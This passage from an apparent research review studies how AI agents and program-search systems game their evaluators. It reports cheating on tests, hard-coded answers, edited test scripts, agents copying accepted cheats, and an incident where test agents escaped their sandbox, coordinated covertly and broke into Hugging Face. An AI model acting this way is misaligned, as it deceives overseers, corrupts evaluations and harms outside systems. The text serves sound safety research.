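Separation leaves loopholes in the evaluator itself, which someone has to find and close. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first told three models to pass the tests of 1,968 agent tasks without doing the work, and didn't show them the evaluators' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Zeng and colleagues later counted 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both figures measure how weak the evaluators were, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

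The repair loop gives language models three roles. The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. The fixer reads the successful attack and changes the evaluator to reject it. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the software discards the fixer's change if the solver fails. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with the fairly weak Gemini 3 Flash and then tested the repaired evaluators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

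| Share of attempts that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

On Terminal Bench, about one in seven of the honest solutions that had passed before the repairs failed after them. In one task, an agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test blocked fake results but also rejected sound solutions that used a slightly different method.

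The 98% for honest KernelBench solutions needed an extra repair. To save money, the researchers had used a fixed reference program as the solver. The fixer blocked the standard way of loading a custom kernel. The reference program never loaded kernels that way, so it kept passing, but the final evaluator rejected every honest solution in the test. The researchers called the fixer again with one rejected solution as an example, and it removed the faulty restrictions without letting any of the test attacks back in.

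A better check can't fix some tasks. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it so nobody can recover the data, but an ordinary deletion looks the same inside the test container.

### Whether patching converges

The zeros for KernelBench don't rule out remaining exploits. Even if the 133 attacks with known exploits had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The researchers also collected the attackers' kernels only once and scored the same kernels against every version of the evaluator. The attackers therefore received no feedback, whereas a discovery search would keep adapting to the scores.

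The later experiment by Zeng and colleagues followed Terminal Bench through 15 rounds of repair. The hacker and fixer used GPT-5.6-Luna, and the stronger Opus 5 tested the results:

| State of the evaluator | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the evaluator's code | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
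| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

A much larger share of honest solutions passed than in the first study. Zeng and colleagues replayed stored honest solutions after each repair, had a model review the change, and asked a solver for a fresh solution. Without these precautions, the share that passed fell to 71.2%.

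Attacks without hints levelled off at about 12%. Attacks with the evaluator's code were still falling, but by less than one percentage point per round over the last five rounds. Even if that pace continued, they would take about 80 more rounds to reach zero.

The repairs to one KernelBench task show why new exploits keep appearing. The fixer first protected the stored reference answers and the reference code. The hacker then switched from tampering to exploiting loopholes in the timing, so the fixer checked the output of every timed run and finally gave each run a new input. The next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the evaluator as robust. But an attack that works 20% of the time would fail three times in a row about half the time.

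A loop can also stop because its hacker is too weak. In one version of the first study, the hacker had no access to the evaluator's code and the fixers didn't share repairs between tasks. After two rounds, that loop classified a KernelBench evaluator as robust, but Claude Opus 4.7 still hacked it in 61% of attempts, the same rate as without repairs.

Patching by a weaker model helps against a stronger one and is cheap, at about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task. The evidence suggests that it makes exploits rarer but does not eliminate them. How much this helps a discovery system depends on the length of the run. If repairs cut the chance of an exploit from 1 in 2,000 candidates to 1 in 12,000, the risk in a run of 1,000 candidates falls from 39% to 8%, but in a run of 100,000 an exploit remains almost certain.

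None of these studies tested the same evaluator against several generations of models. The attackers were also told to cheat, so the results don't show how often a discovery system without that instruction would find the remaining exploits.

### A second model as inspector

Vesper, the system that Ishibashi and colleagues tested on the circle problem, uses a second agent to read each candidate's code after scoring. If the agent flags a suspected exploit, the candidate can't become a parent. The researchers compared runs with and without this agent at the same token budget. In the runs without it, they discarded scores above 3, which are geometrically impossible.

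| Model that wrote the candidates | Could it search past attempts? | Best valid score with inspector | Best valid score without inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The inspector never led to a better valid result. For the stronger model, it improved only the unfiltered scores, though Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped. Inspection also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. With only two runs per setting, the small differences between scores may be due to chance.

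An inspector could be more useful on a problem where nobody knows the highest possible score and no simple cut-off is available. But it can miss exploits and reject legitimate programs, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't report either error rate.

Evo-Bench used two kinds of inspection. Some of its tasks require web searches, so a scanner checked the pages that a model retrieved for known benchmark answers. A language model then audited the full record of every run for attempts to get around the scanner. The audit found attempts that the scanner had missed, all by one of the nine models, MiniMax M3. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result. Nobody knows whether the audit missed other attempts.

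Google advises users to calculate scores in code rather than with a language model. An inspector that can only reject candidates fits that advice because it can't raise a score. A program that gets past the inspector can still keep an undeserved score.

### What a formal proof settles

An evaluator can use a proof checker instead of test cases. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. If Lean is the evaluator, a candidate can't benefit from gaps between test points, because a proof of a theorem about every *n* must cover every *n*.

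Lean's acceptance of a proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what the user meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. A careless version in Lean uses natural numbers, which include zero there, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

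If a mistake in formalising a problem makes the statement false, a search for a proof would fail. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found oversimplified statements in a widely used benchmark. A model that proves one of these gets full credit by using a loophole, even though its proof is valid.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so this wasn't gaming. But a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean would think Lean had checked more than it did.

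Careful human review doesn't remove all such errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people wrote in Lean and reviewed by hand. Language models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. In another 7, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needs to be true.

Proof searches can help to find faulty statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of research problems in Lean, started at Google DeepMind. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and their successes mostly reveal errors in the wording. The provers thus find flaws that a system could exploit, and people correct them. One statement of a problem by Paul Erdős contained an unintended extra assumption when an AI system proved it, but the proof didn't use the assumption,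 so the result stood.

Writing the statement before the search also helps. OpenAI's proof that fluid equations with an outside force can break down used a statement from this collection, with only technical changes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) object in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to OpenAI's written proof. Their objection is a reason not to treat the Lean check as a check of the written argument, but it doesn't undermine the theorem, which has its own proof in Lean.

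Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof. The bug was outside Lean's core and required an option that trusts compiled code. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof had used this option. The developers fixed the bug within five days. Users can reduce this risk by reading that list and running the proof through a second, independent checker.

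Discovery systems often produce programs, and the formal statement for a program is a specification of what it should do. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an automated audit flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications as faulty at least once. One common cause is that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a specification for a bank program requires the balance minus the withdrawal to be at least zero, every withdrawal satisfies it, even one larger than the balance.

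Some goals also depend on measurement. A proof can establish that a GPU kernel multiplies matrices correctly, but a user who wants a fast kernel still has to time it.

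## Evidence from general-purpose agents

General-purpose agents often have no score to raise in ordinary use, but researchers can give them a task with an automatic check and record how they pass. In such tests, the share of agents that cheat ranges from 0% to 100%. The rate is highest among agents with access to another agent's successful cheat. Program search closely resembles this last setup because its prompts contain earlier high-scoring programs.

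### A teammate's accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent got a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, such as 5 for the sum of 2 and 2, so every correct program failed a test. The instructions banned changing the tests or writing special code for the test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore follow the rules, but it couldn't pass all the tests without breaking them.

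Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of 60 agents that worked alone, 4 cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' programs from the previous round. Each program was labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't, and honest programs never passed. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

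This comparison may overstate the record's influence, because chance didn't decide which agents saw a cheat. If some problems are easier to cheat on, teams with those problems would produce more cheats in every round. Vaid therefore also ran experiments with records prepared in advance:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
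| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, probably explains why gpt-5.6-luna cheated so often without an example. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

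Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the label "accepted" as permission, and the cheat itself gives them a method that passes. The experiments support both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then had one of these cheats in their record, 59 cheated anyway.

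Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record labelled it as accepted.

On one problem, cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

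### Earlier winners in program search

In program search, an exploit that appears in a later prompt plays much the same role as a cheat labelled "accepted", and the effect on a search could be large. In Ishibashi and colleagues' set-up, the top program on an island is the parent of about 70% of new candidates there. If that program is an exploit and the model reacts to it as gpt-4.1 did to one accepted cheat, the share of exploits among new candidates would be 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 9%, or about 63%. The 86% and 9% rates come from a different kind of task, so this is only an illustration.

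Vaid's agents wrote their own programs and could ignore the record, whereas new candidates in program search inherit exploits from their parents. Exploits would therefore spread even if the model had no tendency to imitate, as they did among Ofria's digital organisms. A model that does imitate can also read one exploit and write a similar one in a program that didn't inherit it.

Program search has no teammates, but that probably matters less. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate.

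Vesper, which uses a second agent as an inspector, bars flagged programs from becoming parents. Vaid's results suggest that a system should also keep flagged programs out of prompts, even as examples of what to avoid, because a third of agents cheated after reading a rejected cheat. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

### The July 2026 incident

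The most serious known case of cheating by general agents extended beyond the developer's systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production systems. The AI system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and did not yet know which language model was used in the attack.

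Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models responsible were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". It had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark and broke into its systems to get them.

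In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified four model behaviours as causes of the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Agents that were supposed to work separately had used a shared internal system as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up the work.

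Impossible tasks played a role in the incident. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Similarly, AlphaEvolve turned to manipulation in the three-guards puzzle, where the correct strategy couldn't earn full winnings.

The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores. Most agents had already obtained the right flag, also by cheating. But some had read the benchmark's published scoring rules, which require the agent to find the flag through the intended flaw, and kept searching for a solution that would satisfy this rule, even though OpenAI's version of the evaluator checked only the flag. A discovery system would not have selected for this extra effort, because it keeps what raises the actual score.

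The evidence on what the agents were trying to do is mixed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the written reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

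The incident only partly fits the three types of gaming. Leaving the test environment resembles limit-breaking, although the limit was on network access rather than time, computing power or storage. Submitting a copied flag was loophole use, because the evaluator accepted any correct flag, however the agent had found it.

It is also weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

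### Rates for agents that work alone

Other evaluators have found milder cheating in many models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers security tasks with explicit rules about what an agent may attack. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. AISI found no clear trend between cheating and model capability.

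AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating, so the true rates may be higher. The most extreme attempt was on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 older models on tasks that could be solved honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The prompt didn't mention cheating. In one task, an agent had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The visible check only confirmed that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file.

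The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding shortcuts, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models. The Claude increases are small enough to be chance, but chance does not explain a rise in all 13 models.

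Thaman also tested a hardened environment, with stricter checks and less access to files that an agent didn't need. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), first released in November 2025, compared three commercial coding agents on 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution file, tests and the script that ran them. It could read and edit everything in the folder, but the researchers kept 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, out of it.

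Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Either their tests accepted only one of several correct answers, or some of the tests contradicted the problem statement.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problems: hard-coded answers or modified tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Clear problems: heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Ambiguous problems: hard-coded answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

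The low rates amount to only five cases in 435 attempts. The high rates are based on nine problems per agent, so 44.4% means four problems. Still, the difference between clear and ambiguous problems is large for all three agents, which agrees with the other evidence that agents cheat more when honest work is unlikely to pass.

Gabor and colleagues count heuristics separately from reward hacking. A program that solves small inputs correctly and returns 0 for large ones may be the best an agent could manage in ten minutes. A discovery system would give such a program the same score as a general solution if the tests did not distinguish the two.

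### Successful cheats in old records

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST used a language model to search for cheating in the records of evaluations that NIST had already run for other purposes. People checked the successful cases. Hamin and Edelman describe this search in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* and define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. NIST's *Background* to this work explains that cheating is judged by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule.

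Hamin and Edelman distinguish "solution contamination", in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded through contamination, for example by looking up a later version of the code with the bug fixed. At least 0.2% succeeded by gaming the tests.

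The rate was 4.8% on a security benchmark where agents had to use a specific known flaw to affect a server. Some agents instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding, and the evaluator counted this as success. Google DeepMind's jailbreak search also mistakenly counted a crashed server as a success.

These figures include only cheats that worked. CAISI found that attempts were much more common. On a set of hacking puzzles, all 14 models tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, but no guess succeeded. Some agents edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the originals before grading.

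Newer models may look up answers far more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a June 2026 audit by the software company Cursor. The audit covered 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and a language model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. The benchmarks and methods differ, so the increase from 0.1% can't be attributed to the models alone.

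Asking an agent not to cheat doesn't reliably help either. Rogero reproduces a test that METR published in 2025, in which the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the agent to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Rules had a similarly weak effect on most of the machine-learning agents in BAITBENCH.

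### Judges, held-out tests and written reasoning

Held-out tests were a weak detector of reward hacking in EvilGenie. Only two of the five clear cases showed the expected pattern of passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones. Two others were hard-coded solutions that also failed some of the visible tests. In the fifth, Gemini modified the test script but also wrote a correct program, which passed all the tests.

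Four legitimate programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden test, usually because they were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. Three of Claude's heuristics passed all the tests. The two hard-coded solutions that failed visible tests would matter less in program search, because their scores would be low.

Language models did better as judges. Each judge read the problem and the final program. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the ambiguous problems, every judge missed two or three cases, though people could reasonably disagree about what counted as cheating there.

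The judges' record on clear problems may look better than it is, because people reviewed the submissions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged but only a sample of the rest. An exploit that no detector caught would probably not have counted as a miss. Gabor and colleagues also note that judges have done much worse on large software projects than on short contest programs.

An agent's written reasoning can reveal cheating, but not reliably. The models whose reasoning Thaman could read gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, usually presenting the exploit as a way to save time. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating action. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong in less than half of cases.

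### What training changes

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning increases gaming comes from a comparison of two DeepSeek models in Thaman's benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four groups of tasks.

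Thaman cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in all of their later training. Reinforcement learning alone also can't be enough to cause gaming, because the Claude models that scored zero were trained with it.

The small percentages may also be unreliable. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 in one group of tasks. Even with only one exploit, a rate that low would require more than 200 observations, and the paper's sample sizes appear to allow at most 95 per group. Rounding is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.6% against 13.9%.

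OpenAI's review of the July incident supports the same conclusion. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the security tests.

According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that learned to hack its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Thaman describes the tasks as programming with tools and notes that the wider misbehaviour appeared in some evaluations.

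Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only the chats could have concluded that the problem was solved.

A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed. If the prompt permits special code for the test inputs, a model that writes such code is following instructions, so the reward doesn't reinforce disobedience. The model still learns the hack, but is less likely to develop other kinds of misbehaviour from it. Rogero writes that nobody fully understands why this works, that it has known gaps, and that its developers recommend it only alongside other defences.

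A frozen model can't acquire such a lasting habit during a search, but examples in its prompt can temporarily affect its behavior. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

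## Whether discovery systems are good models of general agents

Discovery systems could be good models of general agents in three senses. Their gaming might predict which kinds of exploits general agents will use, how often they will use them, or which remedies will stop them. One prediction can hold while another fails. For example, coding agents could use every exploit found in AlphaEvolve but use them a thousand times less often, and a remedy that holds up against ten attempts by an agent could fail in a search with ten thousand candidates.

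### Kinds of exploits

The evidence is best for kinds of exploits. Several tricks from program search have close counterparts in general agents:

| Exploit | In program search | In general agents |
|---|---|---|
| Submit something empty | GenProg's sorting program returned an empty list | DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted an empty model file |
| Crash the target | A jailbreak search crashed the servers | Agents overloaded a server instead of using its known flaw |
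| Get hold of the answer | Programs got the oracle to repeat the hidden function | Agents looked up published bug fixes |
| Disable the check | The Darwin Gödel Machine deleted its logging markers | Gemini changed a test script |

Discovery systems and general agents probably share some exploits, because the same families of language models write the code in both. Wang and colleagues go further and propose one mechanism for reward hacking in general. They sort exploits into four levels: exaggerating surface features such as length, reaching the right output by a shortcut, exploiting the judge, and changing the environment. Program search has produced examples of the last three (the GPU kernel that wrote a constant, the puzzle comments that misled a labeller, and the deleted markers). Surface features matter less when the evaluator is exact, because making a program longer doesn't make its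 cap set larger.

Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind both kinds of system, carry old failures forward and can "supercharge" them. In the 1990s, for example, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to walk quickly. He scored them on the horizontal speed of their centre of mass, and some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of walking. Reinforcement learning later produced similar bodies. Because different methods led to the same trick, Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking isn't specific to any one of them.

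Their example of supercharging comes from the dungeon game NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgments of progress in the game to build a reward for a trained agent, which had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, but it did this by staying on the first level and eating a monster that causes hallucinations. These make the appearance of nearby monsters change at random. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted that as success. Earlier methods hadn't found this exploit. The researchers suspected that the language model's knowledge had made the agent better at exploring.

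In another of their stories, an agent that had learned Minecraft from videos of human players exploited a menu glitch to get the reward for a crafting table without making one. A version that had learned only from the first few minutes of games, when players consistently make tables properly, didn't exploit the glitch. Human knowledge can therefore also make gaming less likely, if it includes a strong example of the intended method.

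Programs also give a model unusually open-ended options, because a program can affect the computer that evaluates it. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that on CloudCast, a cloud-computing task, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that inspected the call stack, Python's record of which functions are running. The program searched for functions with names such as "eval" and "runner" and tried to score several solutions with them so it could return the best one. This is loophole use, because the program tried to use the evaluator without changing it. Agents in one of OpenAI's training runs also searched for evaluation code.

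However, general agents can do things that a candidate program cannot. The agents in the July 2026 incident passed messages to each other and broke into another company's systems, which an isolated program that returns a list of numbers cannot do. Agents can also deceive people who are watching them. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot that human judges rated over video. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object. The exploits seen in discovery systems are therefore a useful but incomplete list of what to expect from agents.

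### Rates

The rate of evaluator gaming in a discovery system is hard to apply to agents because the search selects the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose one model writes an exploit in 1 of every 100 candidates and another in 1 of every 1,000. In a run of 10,000 candidates, both will almost certainly produce at least one exploit, so comparing finished runs would hide the tenfold difference. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how often exploits appear among all candidates, not just the winners. They should also count each exploit only when it first appears in a lineage, because inherited copies would inflate the rate.

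Rare exploits also matter for general agents, even without a search that selects for them. If people give an agent a million tasks, an exploit with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each task will occur about 100 times. But a search builds on the exploits it finds, whereas an ordinary user gets one bad result and the next user's agent usually starts afresh.

The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. A discovery system is told to raise a score, while someone who asks an agent to repair a website may not mention a score. High rates of gaming in program search might therefore result more from the prompt than from any tendency of the model. Although agents often game their tests even when told not to, as in the METR test that Rogero reproduces, a single sentence about which code is accepted probably made cheating far more common in Vaid's experiments. An effect that large could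 easily hide a real difference between two models.

The search also doesn't change a frozen model's weights. This is a weakness for studying how training creates gaming, but it helps with measurement. The thousandth prompt goes to the same model as the first, so any lasting change in behaviour must come from what the prompt contains.

Discovery systems tend to have more exact evaluators than agents do, so they might understate how often agents would game a looser one. But an evaluator can be exact about the wrong quantity. *ThetaEvolve* describes such a mistake in AlphaEvolve's published code for a problem about functions that can take negative values. A calculation on the function gives a list of numbers *c*₁, *c*₂, and so on, and the aim is to make the largest of their absolute values small. The two formulas differ only in where the absolute value goes:

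- what the problem asks for: max |*c*ₖ|
- what the code calculated: |max *c*ₖ|

For the numbers 1, 0.5 and −5, the correct value is 5, but the code returns 1. With the correct formula, AlphaEvolve's function scores substantially worse than its reported record of 1.4557. The function behind the previous record, from 2010, also fails to reach its reported value, so this looks more like a shared mistake about the problem than an exploit that AlphaEvolve found.

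Differences between evaluators also limit how well an exploit rate from one system predicts the rate in another. In Oved and colleagues' runs, exploits were fairly common among the winning programs on one task and absent on two others with better evaluators. If rates vary that much within program search, we can't expect a rate from AlphaEvolve to hold for a coding agent. The ranking of models by how likely they are to game the evaluator might carry over.

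### Remedies

Keeping the evaluator out of reach prevents much tampering in both settings. In *ThetaEvolve*, each program saves its answer to a file, and an evaluator that the program can't edit reads the file. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao et al., 2026) describes stricter controls for a system in which one model writes tools and instructions for another. A generated tool can edit and score a candidate, but it can't read the evaluator's code or use the network. It can also score a candidate on part of the data, but only a limited number of times, because otherwise it could evade the cap on full evaluations. Ma and colleagues caution that outsiders can't yet verify these controls.

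Few general agents could do their work under such tight restrictions. An agent that compares insurance policies needs network access, unlike a program that returns the positions of 26 circles. The principle of separating the evaluator still applies to agents, but much of the isolation is impractical for them.

People also inspect the winning outputs of discovery systems, a protection that agents often lack. Dharna and colleagues argue that science has unusually good ways to correct false results, including replication, proof, experiment and expert review. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that the organisers of a GPU programming competition reviewed the winning kernel and noted that it stored intermediate values at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could make results unstable in full-scale use, a risk that an evaluator with a fixed tolerance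 wouldn't have detected.

Inspection affects which results people accept but not which programs the model writes, so the logged candidates remain useful evidence about the model. Inspection is also laborious. One mathematician whom Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes", and few users of general agents would put in that effort for an everyday task.

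Discovery systems sometimes beat the best human results, which makes them useful for testing checks that more capable agents will need. Nobody knows in advance how high a legitimate score can go, so a surprisingly high score could come from a discovery or an exploit. On CloudCast, legitimate programs scored up to about 0.01 and programs that gamed the evaluator typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program above 0.015. That cut-off would also discard a legitimate program that scored more than 50% higher than the earlier ones, and it would keep an exploit that scored 0.012.

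Researchers can verify many mathematical records directly. The mathematician Davide Torlo reviewed two bounds in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, each of which follows from an explicit step function. Anyone can confirm them by calculating a quantity at finitely many points and checking a few conditions. Direct checks let researchers establish afterwards which results were exploits, but they also limit the comparison with general agents. An agent's advice on a company's strategy may be as hard to check as it was to produce, and discovery systems offer little evidence about remedies for evaluator gaming in that kind of work.

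Researchers can also vary the number of candidates and the quality of the evaluator while keeping the task the same. Ma and colleagues, for example, varied the number of proposals per round from 2 to 32 over 15 rounds. With 32 proposals, the best circle packing scored 2.515, compared with 2.074 for the best of the smaller settings. Counting exploits at each setting would show how gaming grows with the amount of search. Thaman's results suggest that, for agents, the length of the task may matter more than the number of attempts.

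### Systems that train the model during the search

Some newer discovery systems update the language model as they search, which weakens the objection that discovery systems can't form habits. *ThetaEvolve* adds reinforcement learning to a loop like AlphaEvolve's. It trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on circle packing, then froze the model and tested it on other mathematical problems. The trained model improved programs faster, on average, than the original did. Training on one search can therefore leave a useful habit that carries over to other problems. A habit of exploiting evaluators might carry over too, but the experiment didn't test this.

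Reinforcement learning also creates a new way to game the system, because the model would earn a high reward every time it copied the best program. In a search with a frozen model, copying gains nothing because the database already contains that program. *ThetaEvolve* therefore penalises any program that matches one in the database, apart from comments. If the comparison is purely textual, renaming a variable would avoid the penalty.

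TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trains on a single problem for 50 steps with 512 attempts each, at a cost of about $500. Because only the best result counts, not the average, it gives each attempt a weight proportional to

e^(β × score),

so the highest scorers have the most influence on the model. The method chooses β separately for each group of 64 attempts, so that the weights always differ from equal weights by the same overall amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log 2.

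This rule determines how strongly a single exploit can affect training. Suppose one attempt in a group of 64 is an exploit and the other 63 all have the same lower score. Solving for β gives the exploit about 31% of the total weight, compared with 1.6% if all attempts counted equally. Because β adjusts to the gap between the scores, an exploit with an absurdly high score has no more influence than one that looks like a modest record.

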